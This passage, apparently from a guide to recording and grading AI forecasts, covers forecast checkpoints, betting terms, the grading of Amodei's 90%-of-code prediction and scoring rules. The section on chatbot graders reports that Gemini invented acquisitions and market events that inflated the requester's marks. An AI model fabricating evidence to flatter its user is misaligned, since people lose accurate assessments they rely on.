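Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but charitably allowed the first half. The forecast is clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027. The grade is less certain if AI has only one of them, although Greenblatt considered automating AI research the minimum that Anthropic was predicting.

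The source of evidence is the weakest part of his version. Employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has automated their research. Outsiders may have to wait to find out, especially if a company doesn't release its best system. The other two abilities could take longer to demonstrate, even with full access.

Anthropic didn't give a probability, and its wording varied. The announcement said "we expect", but the submission said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei's original essay added that it might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and put his own probability at around 6%. A commenter on the forum version of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* suspected that the forecast was a slightly stale "company line" that Anthropic would eventually revise or quietly drop. A stated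 percentage would have made either change easier to notice.

A deadline in mid-2027 gives people little time to prepare if the forecast is right. Greenblatt therefore worked backwards to find what should happen earlier. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches roughly this level in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had got only as far as the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027. Every stage therefore had to take about 60% as long as in the scenario (17 / 27 ≈ 0.63). He adjusted the details by judgement and arrived at these checkpoints:

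| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work inside an AI company that AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | 1.3 times | about half of tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | most tasks of many months, and 90% of those of a few weeks |
| December 2026 | not stated here | all or virtually all research engineering |
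| February 2027 | not stated here | all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | not stated here | everything in the definition of powerful AI |

A fivefold speed-up means AI is as useful to the company as making all its engineers think, type and talk five times as fast. Greenblatt expected December 2026 to roughly match the March 2026 row.

He also recorded his reasons. METR's trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of only about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating an engineer's whole job. He thought breakthroughs large enough to break such a trend happened roughly once a decade in AI. Even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, he estimated that overall AI progress would be only about 70% faster, because research also depends on other things. He had some sympathy for the counterargument that the trend had a short history, since agents could hardly do software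 tasks at all 18 months earlier. Partly for that reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be speeding up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

Writing down the reasons helped him find his mistake. He explained in a later Redwood Research post that by March 2026 he had concluded that AI's 50% time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas was around 20 times its horizon on METR's tasks, not about 4 times as he had expected. His assumption that AI's horizon on tasks inside AI companies was about half of METR's figure had held up better, as he now put it at a half or a third.

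That assumption allows a rough check of the table. Press reports on METR's November 2026 update give the best models a time horizon of about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, halving it gives two or three days, which falls between the rows for March and June 2026. Progress would then be several months behind the timeline that Greenblatt attributed to Anthropic, but ahead of his own. The speed-up column is much harder to check. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported to METR is well above the fivefold checkpoint for September, but it came from informal polls and interviews. Greenblatt had warned that the speed-up might be tricky to judge and hadn't named a measurement that would settle it. The main forecast stays open until July 2027.

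Greenblatt also said in advance how he would respond to the evidence. If the June row came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he would lower his probability of fully automated AI research before 2029, and he thought Anthropic should in that case admit it had been wrong. Such commitments make it harder for either side to reinterpret disappointing evidence later.

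### Where to file a forecast

Places to file a forecast differ mainly in who controls it afterwards. Metaculus is a website where many people forecast the same questions, Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money, and Fatebook is a tool for logging personal predictions. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) is a ledger in which someone other than the forecaster collects and grades published forecasts.

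| Place | Who words the question | Who resolves it | Whether edits leave a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal page | the forecaster | the forecaster | only if the author marks them or someone saved a copy |
| Annual survey | the organisers | the organisers | depends on the organisers, though a closing date prevents late entries |
| Metaculus | a named user or staff member | Metaculus staff | the page shows when the question opened, closed and resolved |
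| Manifold | any user | usually the same user | dated updates appear below the original rules |
| Fatebook | the forecaster | the forecaster | the tool dates forecasts, but others see only what the user shares |
| Third-party ledger | the editor, often by paraphrase | the editor | depends on the editor, so readers need the original |

A personal page has room for reasons and conditions, but the forecaster is also the judge. Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. One of his predictions for 2026 is that work on new approaches, such as combining language models with older symbolic methods, "will escalate". He doesn't say how to measure this, so he can probably count the prediction as correct. A forecaster could reduce this problem by asking a critic to agree to the wording beforehand.

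Surveys let readers compare forecasters because everyone answers the same questions, but the organisers may also be competing. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland, who works there, explains that he stayed anonymous on the previous year's leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method. This prevents him from advertising a good rank he had helped decide, although the ranks of his colleagues, who were named, still depended on his decisions.

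Years after a forecast is made on Metaculus, a stranger can still reconstruct what happened. In September 2022, qumeric (2022) posted *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, a question about an informatics contest, with a closing date of 2079. The page shows a community forecast of 28 November 2025 and a result of 3 February 2025.

Markets add a price that moves with the news, but the price can be a poor guide for distant events because traders who can profit sooner elsewhere have little reason to correct it. When Manifold opened a market on the mathematical olympiad in 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and called the trade "a steal", but complained that it would tie up the money for years.

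Ledgers are useful for grading people who would never grade themselves, but the editor may change what they said. The AI Prophecy Index tracks 56 predictions from three people. One entry gives Cotra's forecast as an 80% chance that AI will play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. Her own version also ruled out special training for the game and allowed only a generic scaffold, which makes success considerably harder. The site labels each assessment "AI-assisted" and advises readers to check the source. Its entry on the 2026 mathematical olympiad wrongly credits the previous year's gold to Google's AlphaProof and wrongly implies that AI had to solve all six problems. The winning systems were experimental language models that solved five, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains.

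Another ledger, *2025 in AI predictions*, places the speaker's words above each verdict, so readers can notice when a verdict is too simple. For example, one person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. That didn't happen, and the ledger marks the forecast "False", but someone who says 60% expects the event not to happen four times in ten.

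Most forecasters would probably do best to publish their wording and reasons on their own page and, if Metaculus has a matching question, to enter the number there too.

### Dates, copies and revisions

A few weeks can make a large difference to how impressive an AI forecast is. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 was still open, so the organisers also ranked the 138 people who answered before the announcement separately from the 275 who answered after it. Kokotajlo came 41st overall and 8th among the early respondents.

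The date on a web page is weak evidence because the page's owner can change it. Programmers can also change the dates in an ordinary version-control system. It is safer to have someone else record the date. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine will save a dated copy of a public page on request. Site owners can ask the Archive to remove copies, so a forecaster who expects a dispute should also email the text to a few people. An email newsletter does this automatically, and its author can't later edit the copies in subscribers' inboxes.

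Forecasters who can't publish their text yet, for instance because their reasons would reveal an employer's plans, can publish a hash of it instead. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that produces the same string. The forecaster posts the string now and the text after the deadline. Anyone can then run the function on the text and check that the strings match.

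Hashed forecasts have two weaknesses. If the text is short and predictable, such as "my median is 24 hours", a reader can uncover it by hashing the same sentence with every number from 1 to 1,000 until one matches. Adding a long random phrase to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the forecaster keeps the phrase and reveals it too. A dishonest forecaster could also post hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask for the texts behind all the hashes a person has posted.

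Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, so a good record keeps each old number beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines, reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that outperforms human coders later during 2025, reaching "late 2029" by January 2026. In April he moved it to an earlier date. A reader who saw only the latest figure would miss both changes. FutureSearch has an interest in this account, since its own more conservative forecast of 2032 looked better as the others moved towards it.

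Graders should treat each dated number as a separate forecast, because a record containing only the newest one would hide any error in the earlier ones. After Claude Opus 4.6's result, Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* in March 2026 and left her January forecast in place. According to the AI Prophecy Index, she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If the figure turns out to be 60 hours, her January median will have been too low and her March forecast too high.

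A forecast's original wording matters as well as its number. In August, Cotra thought events had clearly refuted her prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the matter proved more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### What a wager adds

A bet makes an error costly, and the odds give some idea of what each side believes. The greatest benefit of a bet may be that the opponent has a reason to look for flaws in the wording.

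Christiano was far more precise in a 2022 bet than in the warning he gave in November 2026. The bet was with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, about whether AI would soon win gold at the mathematical olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defined the event as an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest reaching gold in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano recorded his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. He separately gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and he wrote a rule for deciding which problem that was.

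Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit (the base-2 logarithm of 16/8). If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit (the logarithm of 92/84), because both men had thought that outcome likely. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A commenter thought this was far too large an update for a question neither man had thought much about, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

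The wording was still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano required an AI built before the contest. In early 2025, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market on the bet, argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now counted. Before it took place, he added more terms to the market. The AI had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and would get no partial credit. Its developers had to choose the system before seeing the problems, and they couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

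These terms already covered several objections that the mathematician Terence Tao raised after the contest. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports his point that extra time, reworded problems or a choice among many attempts can turn students who might miss bronze into reliable gold medallists. The olympiad's graders certified Google's score of 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI asked three former medallists to mark its model's work, and they gave it the same score. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the market resolved Yes. Neither model solved the hardest problem, so the event he had given a 4% chance didn't occur in 2025.

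Yudkowsky won, but the result was weak evidence about who understood AI better. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was among the three hardest since 2000. Only one other contest in that period had five problems that easy. Christiano had said at the start that a larger set of bets would be better.

The wager that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced in December 2024 covers more ground. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Seven of them are:

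- following a new film,
- answering questions about a new novel,
- writing accurate short biographies and obituaries,
- mastering almost any new video game within hours,
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases,
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by working with a non-expert,
- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

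The remaining three tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Even if AI manages the other seven, Brundage still needs it to manage one of these three.

Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses if Brundage loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if Brundage wins. Normally, someone should accept Brundage's odds only if they think they have at least a 91% chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). But both men also promised to donate their amounts whatever happens, so the winner only gets to choose where the loser's money goes. Their reputations are probably the larger stake. Readers can infer little about Marcus's confidence from the odds, as a note added to the announcement warns, because anyone who gave himself even a 10% chance of winning would accept his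 side of the bet.

Marcus and Brundage left much to a panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it, as long as it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. The two later clarified what some of the tasks required and made the mathematical one easier. AI now has to convert all of 20 test papers from different fields into computer-checkable form, but those papers may rely only on results that are in existing libraries of computer-checkable mathematics or can be traced back to them by reading a limited number of extra pages. The amendment still listed that number as "TBA".

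In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At the end of that year, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none had solved any. That count is now nearly a year old and comes from one of the two parties to the bet. The bet remains open as of late November 2026, and the result may not come until well into 2028 because the judges may take months to decide.

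## How to decide whether a prediction came true

The judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet can at least work from rules that both men accepted. Most public predictions about AI come with no rules, so a grader has to decide afterwards what the speaker meant and which evidence counts. Someone who makes those decisions with the result already in view can reach almost any verdict. Working in a fixed order makes this harder:

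1. Find the speaker's exact words, the question they answered and the sentences around them.
2. List the readings that a reasonable listener could have had at the time.
3. For each reading, choose the kind of evidence that will settle it before looking up what that evidence shows.
4. Grade each reading separately, at each date the speaker named.
5. State who did the grading and what they stand to gain from the verdict.

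In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. He has since called the prediction "absolutely true", while his company's chatbot graded it "F". Each verdict fits a different reading of what he said.

### The words and their context

Amodei made the prediction in an on-stage interview on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The interviewer had asked about jobs, and whether AI would let people do far more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei picked programming as an area where AI was progressing fastest. He said "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

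He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, decide its overall design, integrate it with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while those tasks remained. He thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too, but he didn't say when.

The first claim therefore came due between 10 June and 10 September 2025, and the second on 10 March 2026. The first was also stronger. "I think we'll be there" suggests a probability above 50%, whereas "may" is compatible with 20%, so a miss on the second claim counts much less against him than a miss on the first.

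The context also shows that Amodei never predicted that 90% of engineers would be fired. He rightly complained in September 2025 that people thought his prediction "was falsified because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

### Whose code, and which lines

"The code" could mean all the software that anyone writes, which is the most literal reading and fits a question about jobs in general. It could also mean the code at Anthropic, since Amodei introduced the prediction with "what we are finding". Ryan Greenblatt, who graded the prediction for Redwood Research in October 2025, chose the Anthropic reading and called it charitable. A small firm that builds simple websites would be an even more favorable choice, since it may well use AI for a larger share of its code than an AI laboratory does. But Anthropic is the company Amodei could observe directly, and he has mostly defended the prediction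 as it applies to Anthropic.

The grader also has to decide whether to count only merged code, which has entered a shared codebase, or all useful code, including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Greenblatt left out code that AI systems produce as training material for other AI systems, because no employee would otherwise have written it. If it counted, a company could reach 90% just by having a model generate programming exercises. He included work that employees might have done with more time, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment.

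The best evidence for Anthropic would be a measured percentage in an official document that explains what was counted. A spokesperson's estimate is weaker, and an engineer's account of his own team is weaker still. Nobody counts all the world's code, so the broad reading has to be judged from samples, surveys and large companies' disclosures.

### At six months

On the broad reading, the prediction missed by a wide margin. When The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to grade it in September 2025, Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs a start-up that sells an AI data scientist, told the publication he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of frontend code, which is the code for the part of a website that users see, but he put the figure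 much lower for the systems behind it. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that the prediction hadn't come true, but noted that code would be hard to measure across whole industries.

These figures are rough, but the prediction would still fail if the surveys were wrong by a factor of two. Better data published later doesn't change that result. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) describes research in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub from the United States, and less elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive had given a figure of about 30% for his company in April 2025.

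The result at Anthropic depends on which lines are counted. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) said the prediction "may be true" inside the company, citing one coder who said Claude wrote 95% of its code. Amodei gave the share that month as "70, 80, 90%", mostly below what he had predicted. A month later, Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote something like 50% of Anthropic's merged lines and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting all useful code, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

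Greenblatt relied on public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and readers can't check the private conversations. He had also predicted that Amodei would be wrong. But Anthropic hadn't published its own figure, and Greenblatt explained his definitions in more detail than anyone else who graded the prediction.

By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and several of the companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Greenblatt accepted that anyone who heard the whole exchange could get roughly the right idea, but objected that Amodei never clearly withdrew the first statement, so journalists repeated it. MIT Sloan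 Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* didn't mention teams in its headline and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in its text.

### At twelve months

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. He hadn't made even small edits by hand for over two months. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. Cherny leads the team likely to use the tool most, so the spokesperson's range is probably the better guide to the whole company.

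Amodei defended his prediction again in February, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers, but called it "a very weak criterion". He then described a series of harder criteria: AI writes all the code, AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, AI does all of today's tasks, and finally demand for software engineers falls by 90%. He said people had mistaken his prediction for the last one.

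He also recalled making the prediction "eight or nine months ago", though about eleven months had passed. This may have been an honest mistake, but a grader who accepted his date would move the six-month deadline from September to November or December, when Anthropic's share was probably much higher.

When the twelve months were up, AI was not writing essentially all of Anthropic's merged code. The spokesperson's range in January went no higher than 90%, and the share measured for May, two months after the deadline, was just over 80%. If scripts are counted, "essentially all" is at least arguable. For the world's software, the prediction was false if the code has to reach production, since even Google put its own share at only about half in late 2025. John Gruber, writing at Daring Fireball that month, thought AI might already generate ten times as many lines as people write, but he was guessing,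 and he counted every line generated for any purpose.

### The figures since then

The measurement for May comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged that month, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. A footnote says the company's leaders had been citing "90% or more" because they included scripts and experimental code. It also calls the lower figure conservative, because Anthropic's system fails to credit Claude with some of its lines and because other programs, not people, wrote some of the lines not credited to Claude. The Decoder put the 90% figure in its headline and the 80% figure in its text.

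Other companies have disclosed lower shares, which Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, collected in 2026:

| Company | Share of code | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 75%, up from 50% in late 2025 | not specified |
| Snap | more than 65% | new code |
| Airbnb | 60% | not specified |
| Robinhood | about 50% | not specified |
| Microsoft | 20% to 30% | code in its repositories and some projects |
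| Chime | 84%, up from 29% four months earlier | shipped code that AI helped with |

As Thubron warns, the figures aren't directly comparable. Chime's could include code that a person wrote with AI suggestions, and Microsoft's may include years-old code.

The newest figure for Anthropic comes from the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Companies word securities filings more carefully than remarks on stage because they can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't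 specify how much of the code is used without human edits. The 90% comes from Anthropic's internal records, and the company warns in the same document that nobody outside it has verified several of its operating figures.

Even this figure changed when Basu repeated it in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic*, writing that Claude had contributed 90% of the company's codebase. The codebase would include everything its engineers wrote in earlier years.

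Another number in the filing suggests that the true share is well above 90%. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If they still typed as much as they did in 2024, their own lines would make up about 2% of the total (1 / 45). For the second quarter, the June report put the increase at eight times, so the same calculation gives 12.5% for people and 87.5% for AI. Both calculations assume that the growth figures and the percentages count the same kind of code, and both credit AI with lines that ordinary programs generate automatically.

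Writing a high share of the code does not imply doing a high share of the work. By Anthropic's own estimates, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D work in the same month that it wrote over 90% of code contributions (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

### The grades

| Reading | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 | 90% by late November 2026 |
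|---|---|---|---|
| All software, code in production | False | False | Probably still false |
| All software, all useful code | Probably false | Probably false | Unknown |
| Anthropic, merged lines | False, at about 50% | False, at roughly 80% | Probably true |
| Anthropic, all useful code | Possibly true | Arguable | True, by the company's estimate |

Amodei was answering a question about everybody's jobs, so he probably meant software in general. If so, he was clearly wrong about the first six months. He was also wrong about Anthropic, by the count most programmers would use.

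He still deserves considerable credit. AI's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from almost nothing to over 80% in about 15 months, so anyone who dismissed the prediction as absurd was probably further from the truth than he was. He also hedged the twelve-month claim and said from the start that programmers would still have work to do. If the filing's "contributions" roughly match merged lines, Anthropic reached 90% no more than about a year after his last date.

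Most of the criticism that holds up is about what he said later. In October 2025 he had better access to the real figure than anyone grading him, and he called the prediction "absolutely true". He also narrowed it to Anthropic and some of its customers after the deadline passed. He had an interest in both, since Anthropic sells the product that was supposedly writing the code. He could have said "we were at half, and I now expect 90% next year", which would have been about right and done him little harm.

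Greenblatt's own forecast should be graded too. He expected a reasonable version of the 90% claim to come true between December 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's conservative count was just over 80% in May 2026, so his forecast was either right or slightly too early. He guessed that he would have won a little over one bit of credit from Amodei, using the unit from Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet.

### When the thing being measured disappears

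In its survey of forecasts for 2025, the AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk level for persuasion from "medium" to "high" during the year. The median answer was 40%. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for rating such risks, and the organisers resolved the question as "N/A", as Epoch AI recounts.

They could have justified grading the question "No", because OpenAI never announced a high rating. But forecasters had been estimating how persuasive the models would become, and a "No" would have rewarded the sceptics for an administrative change. Voiding the question was fairer, but if a company drops a category because its models are about to reach the next level, voiding removes the cases in which the worried forecasters would have been right. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that this happened here, but a grader should ask why a category disappeared.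 A third option is to apply the old definition to the new models, which works only if someone outside the company can run the tests.

It is best to choose among these when writing the question. One extra sentence is enough, such as "If OpenAI removes the category, this question is void unless the last published level was high." Graders should also list their voided questions next to the others. Otherwise a forecaster can improve their record by finding technical reasons to void the misses.

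Sometimes the measure is still usable but the evidence is incomplete. The same survey included RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The organisers settled on a score of 1.13, which came from testing one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven. Epoch AI thought other leading models might have scored higher if tested. For OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the result changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so a forecast of 70% was too high at first and too low after the change. Provisional grades are fine as long as the grader labels them, dates them and says when they will become final.

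### Letter, spirit and lateness

A prediction can also come true without the effects people expected to come with it. Three years before their 2026 interview, Amodei had told Patel to expect systems that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true but felt "spiritually" unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work. Amodei's prediction, as Patel recalled it, didn't include this, so Amodei deserves full credit. Patel's disappointment is a reason to ask a different question next time, and he suggested asking directly about the abilities that matter.

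Forecasters are more tempted to claim credit in the opposite case, when a prediction was right in spirit but its wording didn't come true. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Dan Taylor-Watt reviewed 16 of his predictions about AI and media. One was that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up. Large companies instead hired away start-ups' staff, which can have much the same effect as buying the firm. Taylor-Watt could have claimed that he had seen the trend coming, but he gave himself 0 out of 10. He was right to grade by the wording, though the near miss is worth a note. A forecaster who wants credit for the spirit of a failed prediction should also give up credit whenever the wording came true but the spirit didn't, and few ask for that.

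Graders need a similar rule for predictions that come true late. In February 2024, Taylor-Watt promised to eat his hat if live translation into dozens of languages didn't become a built-in feature of Apple's AirPods Pro. It did in September 2025. He also said he would be astonished if fake images of Taylor Swift and Joe Biden didn't lead to a new federal law. A senator proposed one in June 2024, but it wasn't signed until May 2025. Taylor-Watt concluded that change often takes longer than he expects.

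A forecast is false if the event doesn't happen by the deadline. Otherwise, nobody could be proved wrong for predicting something that is likely to happen eventually. But a company planning its hiring would want to know whether the event came a month late or twenty years late, so graders can mark the forecast false and also record when the event happened. For Amodei's forecast, applied to lines of code merged at Anthropic, the entry would read "False. Due September 2025; probably reached by September 2026."

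### Partial credit

Taylor-Watt graded his predictions with marks out of ten, which are hard to interpret. He gave 5 to his forecast that the AI investment bubble would start to deflate. A 5 could mean that half of the forecast came true, that the evidence was unclear, or that the bubble deflated slightly. His overall mark was 6.8, but his 16 individual marks average 6.1, and he doesn't explain the difference.

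Partial credit is more informative when the grader splits the prediction into parts. Taylor-Watt forecast that AI agents would proliferate but wouldn't be reliable outside a few narrow domains, and the grader can mark each of those two claims true or false. If the prediction is a quantity, the grader can report the error instead of giving a mark. By Greenblatt's estimate, Amodei's prediction about merged lines at Anthropic was about 40 percentage points too high.

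### Who should judge

Forecasters know best what they meant, but they also have the most to gain from a generous reading. Outsiders usually have something to gain too, though less, and they may lack the evidence. Greenblatt, for example, needed private conversations to estimate a number that Anthropic could have looked up. It is sensible for the forecaster to state the intended reading before the deadline and for somebody else to grade the prediction.

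A panel makes sense for important or disputed predictions. Its members should grade separately before they discuss the prediction, and publish their individual verdicts as well as the majority's so that readers can see any disagreement. If three careful people split two to one after reading the same evidence, the prediction's wording was probably ambiguous.

Grading predictions with chatbots costs less than using a panel. In December 2025, Taylor-Watt asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to research and grade all 16 of his predictions, then added his own marks. The averages and matches below come from the marks he published.

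| Grader | Average of the 16 marks | Overall mark given | Marks identical to Taylor-Watt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 8 | 6 |
| Taylor-Watt | 6.1 | 6.8 | n/a |

Claude's close agreement with Taylor-Watt is weaker evidence than it looks. He comments on the chatbots' answers as he gives his marks, so he had evidently read them first.

Gemini invented some of the events it cited. It gave the prediction about Microsoft and Amazon 10 out of 10, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of a company called Synapse AI, which never happened. It gave the bubble prediction 9 out of 10, citing a "Great AI Correction" in August 2025, which didn't happen either. When Taylor-Watt challenged it, Gemini replied that its search results had stopped in August and that it had made up events to fill the gap. A chatbot's account of its own errors isn't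 reliable, but whatever the cause, both inventions favored the person asking. Gemini's mark was higher than Taylor-Watt's on nine predictions and lower on one.

His request may have encouraged this, since it began by asking for a review of "the AI predictions I made". Anyone trying the same thing could leave out who made the predictions, or attribute them to a rival and see whether the marks change.

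A chatbot can misread a prediction as well as flatter the person who made it. Claude's "F" for Amodei, the head of the company that built it, shows no sign of favoritism, but Claude graded a prediction about 90% of "all code", and Amodei's sentence didn't include "all". The grade followed from that reading. A chatbot is therefore most useful after a person has listed the possible readings and chosen the evidence. It can then search for figures and draft a verdict on each reading, with a link for every event it cites. The person should open the links before publishing the grade.

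## How to score a set of forecasts

The simplest way to grade a set of resolved forecasts is to count how many came true, as the annual State of AI Report does with its own predictions. But a count treats a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one, and gives ten near-certainties as much credit as ten surprises. Scoring rules account for the stated probabilities. To account for how hard the questions were, a grader also needs a baseline and, ideally, other people's answers to the same questions.

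### The Brier score and the log score

Weather forecasters met the problem long before anyone forecast AI. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes tempted meteorologists to forecast something other than the weather they expected. He proposed a score that removes the temptation. For a yes-or-no event, its modern form is

Brier score = (q − o)²

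where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gives exactly twice the modern figure. The accountability experiment in Tetlock's tournament also used the doubled scale, so readers should check which version they are looking at before comparing two scores.

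The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = log₂(q) if the event happened, log₂(1 − q) if it didn't

A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less, so here higher is better. A 50% forecast scores −1.

Both rules reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q. The expected Brier score is

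p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and the other term is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%. The expected log score is

p log₂(q) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

The slope of the expected score as q changes is proportional to p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). This slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the expected score peaks at q = p.

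Counting hits does not reward honest probabilities. If a forecast counts as a hit when the outcome given more than 50% happens, someone who believes 70% can expect 0.7 hits per question whether they say 51%, 70% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "proper" if an honest forecast never has a worse expected score than any other forecast, and "strictly proper" if it always has a better one. Counting hits is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

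Scoring forecasts by the average distance between forecast and outcome encourages exaggeration. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that a forecaster who believes an event has probability p but states q has an expected distance of p + q(1 − 2p). If p is 70%, that is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when q is 100%.

The same three writers made this mistake when they introduced a "Brier Index", which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score), for ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores people and AI systems on forecasting questions. They first claimed that this index was strictly proper too. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026, after readers pointed out that with a single question the index is just 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The flaw matters little in practice, because with ten independent questions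 the forecasts with the best expected score are already very close to honest ones.

The index does make Brier scores easier to picture. At that time the leading human forecasters on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.086. Someone who gave 71% to every event that happened and 29% to every event that didn't would get the same score.

### A forecast of 65% against one of 20%

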